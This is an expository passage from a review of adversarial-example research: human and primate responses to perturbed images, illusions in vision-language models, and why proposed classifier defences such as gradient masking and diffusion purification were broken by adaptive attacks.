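When an altered image changes what people see, it is unclear whether they are making a mistake. An adversarial example has to keep its true class, and the usual way to establish a photograph's class is to ask people. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their participants were wrong because viewers with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. But if people keep seeing a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the attack may have turned it into a picture of a bird. Gaziv and colleagues show that a surprisingly small change can do this. That is an important finding about human vision, but it differs from a network labelling an obvious dog as a bird.

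Their results also show that robust networks predict human perception better than standard ones, but imperfectly. Images typically had to be changed about twice as much to produce the same error rate in people as in another robust network of the same kind.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that no known effect on people qualifies as an adversarial example under the definition used for networks. That definition requires that a tiny perturbation can cause any photograph to be classified as any chosen wrong class.

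They made a standard ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile" by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, about two and a half brightness steps. They believe that no perturbation of this size could make people see a crocodile, and call this the crocodile conjecture. Their main reason is that people recognise objects largely by shape, which such a small change can hardly alter.

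They also describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. Participants would look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The table compares these conditions with those of the experiments that measured bias or replacement.

| | Proposed test | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | Gaziv and colleagues |
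|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (0-to-1 scale) | L-infinity 0.01 | L-infinity 0.125 | L-infinity 0.008 to 0.063 | L2 30 |
| Viewing time | At least 100 to 200 ms | 63 to 71 ms | Unlimited | 200 ms |
| Could people choose the original class over the target? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect | Unknown | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control | 3 to 7 points above chance | 60% chose the target |

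Wichmann and Geirhos object that Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. Participants had to choose between related classes, such as cats and dogs, and correctly classified only about 75% of unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures were also so large that they extended well beyond the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. These choices make sense for detecting a weak influence, but the experiment didn't test whether people can be made to mistake a clearly visible banana for a crocodile.

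Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias even with a perturbation budget below 0.01, but their participants only had to say which of two pictures looked slightly more like the target. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16 brightness steps, more than six times the conjecture's limit, which supports Wichmann and Geirhos.

The attack by Gaziv and colleagues comes closest to what the conjecture rules out, since it works on many photographs and towards chosen classes, but the changes it allows are too large. For a picture of this resolution, an L-infinity limit of 0.01 allows an L2 norm of at most 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9, and their L2 limit of 30 is almost eight times that.

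The evidence so far favours the conjecture but can't prove it. An attacker can compute gradients for a network but not for a person, so all of these experiments searched for perturbations on networks and relied on them transferring to people. A failure may therefore only mean that the network was a poor substitute. Elsayed and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and the contrast between robust and standard networks makes it more plausible. For years, people seemed almost immune to perturbations from standard networks, but perturbations of the same size from robust networks later changed most of their answers. A harder test of the conjecture would be to compute the crocodile on the best robust networks, keep every change within 0.01, and ask people what they see.

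## Are adversarial examples like visual illusions?

Researchers often describe adversarial examples as optical illusions for machines. If the comparison is sound, adversarial examples are a side effect of a visual system that otherwise works well, and networks may recognise objects much as people do. If it isn't, adversarial examples suggest that networks recognise objects differently.

### What an illusion is

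A visual illusion is a picture or scene that makes most people misjudge a property of it, such as length or colour, in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have short fins at both ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, points out that the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Illusions therefore reveal something about perception, not just judgement.

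Vision scientists explain some illusions by assumptions that are usually right. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share reflected

The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of the light falling on it and the fraction it reflects, so the brain has to assume something about the lighting to work out how pale the surface is. The checker-shadow illusion, a drawing of a chequered board with a shadow across it, depends on this assumption. Suppose 100 units of light fall on each sunlit square and 50 on each shaded one. A dark sunlit square that reflects 30% and a pale shaded square that reflects 60% both send 30 units to the eye. People see the shaded square as paler, and on a real board they would be right. In the drawing, both squares are printed in the same grey, so people are wrong to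 see one as paler.

People can also make different assumptions about the same picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses "the dress", a photograph that people argued about online because some saw a blue dress and others a gold one. The same light reached everyone's eyes, but the colour they saw depended on the lighting their visual systems assumed.

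Not every illusion has such a clear explanation. Vision scientists still disagree about the cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example.

### Where the comparison holds

Illusions and adversarial examples both cause systematic errors. The same drawing misleads most people, just as the same perturbation often misleads several networks. Both can also exploit cues that normally help. People usually judge surfaces better when they allow for shadows, and networks usually classify photographs better when they use non-robust features.

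Adversarial errors and visual illusions both persist, but this is a weaker similarity. A classifier gives the same wrong label every time it processes the same altered image, and someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees them as unequal. But that person knows the lines are equal, while the classifier has no separate knowledge that its label is wrong.

There are also clear differences:

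- **How people find them.** Most attacks rely on a network's gradients, but nobody needed the gradients of a brain to draw the Müller-Lyer figure.
- **The size of the change.** Anyone can see the fins or the shadow that causes an illusion, but a perturbation of a few brightness steps is hard to notice. Adversarial patches are closer to illusions in this respect.
- **The kind of error.** Most illusions change an apparent size, brightness or colour, while an attack on a classifier changes the category. People who misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines still see two lines.
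- **Time to look again.** Illusions persist however long people look. A standard classifier processes the image once, and the errors that Elsayed and colleagues caused in people depended on a very brief glimpse.

The comparison therefore works better as a possible explanation of why some adversarial examples exist than as a description of the errors themselves.

### Do networks see human illusions?

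If networks learn the same visual assumptions as people, they should make some of the same mistakes on classic illusions. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) cites four studies from 2019 to 2021 that found human-like illusions in deep networks. Vision-language models are harder to test because their training data include famous illusions and explanations of them, so a model may answer from memory without using the picture.

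*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 27 illusions. One was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal discs look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. The researchers asked about the original figures, then changed a property such as the size ratio so that the correct answer flipped. A model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

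GPT-5 was right about 91.72% of the original illusions but only 4.45% of the altered versions. It apparently recognised the figures and repeated the textbook answer. When Sun and colleagues removed the parts that cause the illusion, the same kind of change still reduced its accuracy from 96.55% to 52.24%, so difficulty in seeing the change could account for about half of the original drop. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy instead varied with the strength of the change, while the Qwen models seemed limited mainly by poor vision.

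Watanabe tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. He asked, for example, which line was actually longer. In another version, he told the model that the lines were equal and asked which one looked longer. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that a person who sees the illusion would give. "Thinking" means the model could reason before answering.

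| Model | Asked for the physical fact (%) | Told the truth, asked how it looks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13 | 71 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3 | 81 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4 | 89 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6 | 87 |

The second question encourages the model to name a side, so Watanabe also reversed the parts that cause each illusion. A model biased towards answering "top" would then match the illusion in half of the answers that name a side. Sonnet with thinking matched it in 85% of its answers that named a side, and in all of them for the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without thinking matched it in only 55%.

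The evidence that the models really perceive illusions is still mixed, because their answers also described illusions in some control drawings that should not produce them. For example, 90–100% of answers described a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose corner shapes faced outwards and did not suggest one.

The models' correct answers about physical facts are also weaker evidence than they seem. In nearly all the illusions that compare two things, the correct answer was "same", so a model could succeed by recognising the figure. The models did detect real differences of 10%, but only in drawings without the parts that cause the illusion. Sun and colleagues' changed figures are a better test of whether a model relies on recognition, and GPT-5 failed it. Watanabe acknowledges that his models may have learned how people describe such figures, and he did not test any people.

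### Texture, shape and fine detail

People and networks also differ in the cues they use to recognise ordinary objects. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while standard convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture. A network that relies on texture may be more sensitive to a faint pattern spread across the image.

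This preference is avoidable in machine vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape about as much as people do and made errors that closely resembled human ones. But relying on shape does not by itself show that a model resists attacks.

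Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a related difference in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is by counting its cycles from light to dark and back across the image. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise in this band severely harms human recognition, while noise outside it has little effect.

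Shao and colleagues first studied networks trained to match activity recorded in the human visual system. These networks were more robust than standard ones, and the more they relied on the human band, the more robust they were (a correlation of 0.98). They then trained other networks on images that kept this band intact and scrambled the rest. This did not make the networks more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Pushing networks towards coarser patterns brought only modest gains. Using the same band as people therefore seems to be a by-product of more human-like processing, not the cause of its robustness.

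### Adversarial images in the brain

A perturbation could affect the brain without changing what a person reports. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, used functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow, to look for such an effect. They showed 14 people 48 pictures in four versions: one unaltered, one covered with random noise, and two altered by different attacks that made a network classify the picture as a "gibbon". The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 48 brightness steps.

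Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds. Participants pressed a button when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time for unaltered pictures and 97.7% and 96.6% of the time for pictures altered by the two attacks, so the attacks had no measurable effect on accuracy. The task could not show whether an animal's face looked slightly more like a gibbon's, because both are animate, but it would have shown whether people saw gibbons in pictures of objects.

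Brain activity did differ slightly between the versions. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register the perturbation and later areas correct for it. This is speculative, because the signals were noisy and the differences were small.

Recordings from monkeys provide clearer evidence of sensitivity. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects, were more sensitive to adversarial changes than single units in robust networks. Their results suggest that every recorded site has adversarial examples close to any starting image.

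Guo and colleagues call this a paradox, because primate vision seems stable. They raise the possibility that it isn't robust and that nobody has searched for its weaknesses in the right way. Another explanation is that recognition depends on many neurons together. If a decision uses the average of 100 equally active neurons and an attack raises the activity of one by 50%, the average rises by only 0.5%. To change the decision, the attack has to alter the activity of many neurons in a coordinated way.

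Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed that images can steer the activity of small groups of neurons. They recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while it looked at natural images. Overnight, they fitted a network to these recordings and used it to alter new images, aiming to change the activity in a chosen way while leaving everything else the same. The next day, they showed the monkey the altered images.

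At one site, the natural images produced between 54 and 294 electrical pulses per second, and subtly altered versions produced 514 on average. In tests of more general patterns on three monkeys, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes. The network had predicted stronger and more precise effects, so it was an imperfect model of the brain.

These results show that subtle changes to an image can strongly affect the neurons involved in recognition. But the monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether they saw a different object.

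### What models of the brain can and cannot show

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, attacked models of the human brain. They fitted 14 existing networks, and several robust ones, to scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 ordinary photographs. The models predicted activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places.

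The standard models were about equally accurate on new photographs, but perturbations too faint for people to notice greatly changed their predictions. Perturbations computed on one standard model had little effect on the others. The robust models were more stable, and attacks on them needed larger changes, which people could interpret. For example, an attack meant to raise the predicted activity of the face area made a picture look more like a face.

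McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are better models of the brain, although nobody was scanned while looking at the altered pictures. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that brain activity would stay stable where the standard models' predictions changed. Guo and colleagues' results make this uncertain for single neurons, but it may still hold for brain scans, because each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons.

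The experiment shows that networks can be equally accurate at predicting the brain's response to ordinary photographs, yet make conflicting predictions about its response to small changes in an image. At most one of these conflicting predictions can be right.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Researchers can also look for large changes that a visual system does not detect. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as equivalent, so they show what information it discards. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that looks the same as light of a single yellow wavelength.

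In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to artificial networks. They created images that produced the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* that neither people nor other networks could recognise the images that matched the late layers of standard networks. People recognised images from robust networks much more easily.

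Tausani and colleagues searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while still strongly activating the same network output, such as "cup". They maximised the difference either in the pixels or in one of the network's internal layers. They asked 25 people to classify the resulting images into 12 categories.

People recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's at every level. But when the researchers maximised the difference in deeper layers, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the gap narrowed. In this respect, robust training brought the network closer to human vision for changes in pixels than for more abstract changes. The comparison is approximate, because the images did not activate the chosen output exactly as strongly as the reference. In one set of tests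 on the robust network, the activation was 34% lower on average.

The unrecognisable metamers have no obvious counterpart among human illusions. A person may misjudge the brightness of a square on a chequerboard, but doesn't normally treat a meaningless pattern as equivalent to a photograph of a cup.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested directly whether robust networks divide images into the same categories as people. They used controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. An image generator produced object-like pictures, and a search program adjusted the generator's settings to minimise

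−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives to class A for image x, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. The total is small only if both networks are confident. For example, one network might label the picture "lion" while the other labels it "race car".

The researchers made 1,008 such images with four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. Each network matched individual choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority judgement of the other participants matched the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

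The two networks compared on each image gave it opposite labels, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four networks therefore had to be 50%, but individual networks could have scored much higher or lower. In simulations where people's category choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. None of the four networks came close to this with real participants.

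Images made with the other three networks provide a fairer measure of general agreement. Each network matched people's choices on these images 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make any of the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often.

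This gap probably overstates the disagreement on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images that robust networks already disagreed about. They also acknowledge that individual people might have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. But the participants largely agreed about these images, so they were not simply too ambiguous to classify.

### Why transfer does not prove shared categories

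These results are compatible with the 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which changes computed on a robust network often made people report a chosen animal, because an attack can transfer between two systems that divide images in different ways.

Suppose two measurements, a and b, distinguish cats from dogs. A person sees a dog whenever a is above 5, and a network classifies an animal as a dog whenever a + b is above 10. Both classify an animal with measurements (3, 3) as a cat. The most efficient attack on the network raises both measurements equally. Adding 2.1 to each gives (5.1, 5.1), which both the network and the person classify as a dog, so the attack on the network transfers to the person.

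The network and the person still divide the images into categories differently. The network labels (2, 9) "dog" where the person sees a cat, and labels (7, 1) "cat" where the person sees a dog. The successful attack shows only that one path crosses both boundaries. Researchers find controversial stimuli by searching for images on which the network and the person disagree.

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its label within a small distance of the training images, but doesn't directly constrain how it labels images farther away. A robust network can therefore respond to many of the same changes as people and still disagree with them about unfamiliar pictures.

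### Errors or artefacts?

All these comparisons treat human judgement as the standard. Buckner questions whether a network is always wrong when it relies on something people can't see. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to people. Some useful patterns that networks detect might also be real properties of objects.

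Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" means green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't explain why people expect future emeralds to be green. Quine answered that evolution has made people notice similarities that helped their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust familiar features, but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are unreliable.

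However, a useful pattern may also be an artefact, which is a product of the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun, but its shape depends partly on the lens. Someone who mistakes the flare for an object in the scene has misinterpreted useful information. Buckner argues that non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, and proposes three ways to find out:

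- Researchers could classify the features and trace each type to a cause, such as a particular design choice in the network.
- They could check whether very different methods find the same feature, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others.
- They could test whether the feature helps people to control the thing they are studying, and not just to predict it.

The existing evidence only partly answers this question. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs learn some of the same non-robust features, so these are unlikely to be artefacts of one design. But the networks learned from the same photographs, so they could all have picked up a pattern left by cameras or image compression rather than a property of cats or dogs. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and contained no useful features, fit Buckner's category of artefact poorly, because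 artefacts in his sense help with prediction.

Buckner also argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial example depicts. This seems right for Reznik and colleagues' generated images, where the only standard is what people see. It is less convincing for an altered photograph of a dog, because there was a dog in front of the camera.

As Buckner acknowledges, whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. People looking at the checker-shadow drawing misjudge the shades of the ink but correctly judge the board it represents. A pattern that people can't see may be valuable to a scientist who wants to predict how a protein folds. But a car's sign-reading system has to recover the message the sign gives drivers, so a label that depends on an invisible pattern is an error even if the pattern was useful in the training photographs.

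## Why have most proposed defences failed?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, and other teams have broken most of those they examined closely. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Many failed because they stopped a particular attack from finding adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves.

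### When the gradient disappears

A defender might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, hoping to erase small perturbations. Both 0.52 and 0.53 would become 0.5. Because a tiny change in a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the defender records a high robust accuracy.

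But a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker raise a pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget. Other values, such as 0.50, are too far from a rounding boundary for the attacker to change the rounded value. If the pixel values are evenly spread, an upward shift of 0.031 carries about 31% of them across a boundary, so the average change after rounding is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding would therefore give almost no protection to a linear classifier that adds up thousands of pixels.

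Researchers call this problem gradient masking: the model has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around it. If r is the rounding function and f the classifier, the attacker computes the output f(r(x)) exactly. To compute the gradient, however, the attacker replaces r with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

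∇f(r(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), with u = r(x)

For example, suppose the score for the correct class rises by 3 for every unit of the rounded value. The true slope is 0, but the substitute gives a slope of 3 × 1 = 3, so the attacker lowers the pixel value. If it starts at 0.57 and falls in steps of 0.01, the first steps may not change the score. After three steps the value is 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the score falls by 0.3.

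Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The substitute only has to be roughly right, because the attack takes many steps. But the attacker must still use the real defence to compute the output. When the researchers used the substitute there too, their attacks were far less effective or failed completely.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker when the defence is random, because each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker can average over many draws using Expectation over Transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. In very long computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and the attacker may need to rewrite the problem in different variables.

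"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks did not reduce the robustness of the other two, adversarial training and a variant of it, below the claimed level.

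### Warning signs

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack at a budget of 0.031. But a black-box attack, using adversarial examples computed on a different network, reduced its accuracy to 67%. That should have raised suspicion, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

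Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30% by using a smooth substitute for the encoding. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had been trained only on attacks that the encoding weakened, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

They list four other signs of gradient masking:

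- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the checklist of signs doesn't cover every case of gradient masking, so a defence's passing it is weak evidence that it works.

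### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it knowing exactly how the defence works. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included a test they called adaptive, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, nearly all of which had gone through such tests. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of a comparable undefended model.

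The researchers needed no new techniques. They found that defenders had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't properly measure the attack's success, so the model could still correctly classify even an image that maximised the loss.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. It kept only the k largest numbers in each layer and set the others to zero. With k = 2, the numbers 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If the third number rises by 0.02, they become 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0. These jumps make the gradient unreliable, but an attacker can still try different changes to an image and keep the ones that work.

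Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This makes a new claim of robustness difficult to judge, since the result depends on how hard and how skilfully the defenders tried to break their own defence.

### What AutoAttack tests

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make testing less dependent on the tester. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

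- **APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent on the usual loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss. This avoids failures caused by a badly chosen step size.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It uses gradients but often still works when they are partly masked.
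- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so masking the gradients doesn't stop it.

The loss in the second attack deals with saturation, which makes the usual loss flat when the model is very confident. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat picture with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog, this gives −1.0/1.9 = −0.53. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −100/190, which is still −0.53. A margin between logits, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, would instead grow a hundredfold.

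The next table shows why AutoAttack needs several methods. It gives the accuracy of three defences on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to about 8/255: k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, and one by Pang and colleagues.

| Defence | Claimed (%) | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
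| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The FAB attack did not reduce the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, but Square Attack's random search reduced it to 20.44%. Against Pang and colleagues' defence, an attack using the usual loss had little effect, while one using a rescaled loss succeeded every time.

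Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 models that did not use randomness. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

Even so, they recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Its attacks were fixed before the defence under test was designed, so they can't exploit that defence's particular weaknesses. A defence that scores poorly has failed, but a high score may only show that these four attacks were unsuited to it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

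### Transforming and randomising images

The rounding example is a simple input transformation. In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed several more, including JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of unaltered pictures. The best kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Some involved random choices, which the designers considered crucial because an attacker couldn't know them in advance.

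Athalye and colleagues substituted the identity function for the transformations when computing gradients, and averaged the gradients over random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

Xie and colleagues relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarged a 299 by 299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. A photograph of width s fits in (332 − s)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested an attack that covered a small set of these combinations and reported 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over a much larger set "computationally impossible".

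Expectation over Transformation doesn't need to cover every possible transformation, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the network's accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so the result didn't depend on a single chance misclassification.

### Detecting attacked images

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject attacked images. Ma and colleagues did this with local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an image's distances from its neighbours. After their own adaptive attack on it failed, they argued that the method was hard to evade, though they did not intend it as a complete defence.

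Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector by attacking only the original classifier. They kept altering each image until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label, and the detector missed these images. It had apparently learned to recognise images that had barely crossed into the wrong class.

A better detector still gives a white-box attacker a second model to fool. The attacker can add the detector's score to the loss, or use a method that Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors. To disguise a cat as a dog, for example, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and alters the cat picture until an inner layer of the network responds to both in nearly the same way. A detector that relies on this layer then has little left to distinguish them. (Detecting visible patches is a different problem, because the change is large and confined to one place.)

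### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. PixelDefend, an early example, used an image generator to replace each image with a similar but more probable one. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought the long computation made a full attack impractical. Athalye and colleagues replaced the purifier's gradient with an approximation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

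Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The best known is DiffPure. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it as adding some noise to the input and then removing it with a diffusion model. The added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, so that the model rebuilds a natural picture without it.

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test. According to *NADD* (2026), removing the noise can take several hundred steps, so the full gradient takes a lot of computation, and a common shortcut gives inexact gradients. Substituting the identity function for the purifier when computing gradients doesn't help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change an unaltered image, whereas a diffusion purifier changes it considerably, so the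 identity function is a poor approximation of it.

Two attacks in *Keep It Real* (2025) show how much a defence's measured accuracy depends on the attack method. The first used approximate gradients at a budget of 8/255 and left accuracy at 69%, about the same as random noise did. The second reduced a worst-case measure of accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps, but took two days on two powerful graphics processors for only 64 images. The worst-case figure is also harder to interpret because the purifier's randomness can cause a wrong label on an image that is usually classified correctly.

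DiffPure at first seemed about as robust as adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found early tests had overestimated these gains, and one measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. Once they corrected both, the defence collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several purified copies of an image.

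Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that uses coarse patterns, which a diffusion model has difficulty separating from the natural content of a picture. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on two diffusion purifiers for CIFAR-10, and both scored 0.0%. The test used only 64 images, and the attack keeps the picture looking similar instead of limiting each pixel to a fixed change, so these scores aren't comparable with those at 8/255. The result is still serious because diffusion purifiers are supposed to remove perturbations of any kind.

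A defence that makes attacks slower may discourage some real attackers, but it can also hide weaknesses from researchers. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. The defence was based on the observation that people don't recognise objects from a single sharp image. The eyes constantly make small movements, and the picture is blurred away from the centre of gaze.

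Their network imitates this by classifying several versions of an image at once. It reduces a 32 by 32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges these copies again and stacks them with the full-resolution version. It also adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. An attack has to work at every resolution despite these random changes.

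The defence also uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, the earlier layers still responded mostly as they would to a dog. They trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the outputs with a method they named CrossMax. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes a middle or near-top value for each class instead of the average.

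Suppose five layers score "car" relative to "dog" as −3, −2, −2, −1 and +20. The average is +2.4, so one badly fooled layer would change the label to "car", whereas the median is −2, which keeps the label as "dog". But using the median also affects an attacker's search, because the median responds to small changes in only one score at a time, and a different score can become the median as the attack proceeds.

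Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, better than any previous result. Attacks on the network also tended to produce changes people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust networks often have this property, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that it generally indicates robustness.

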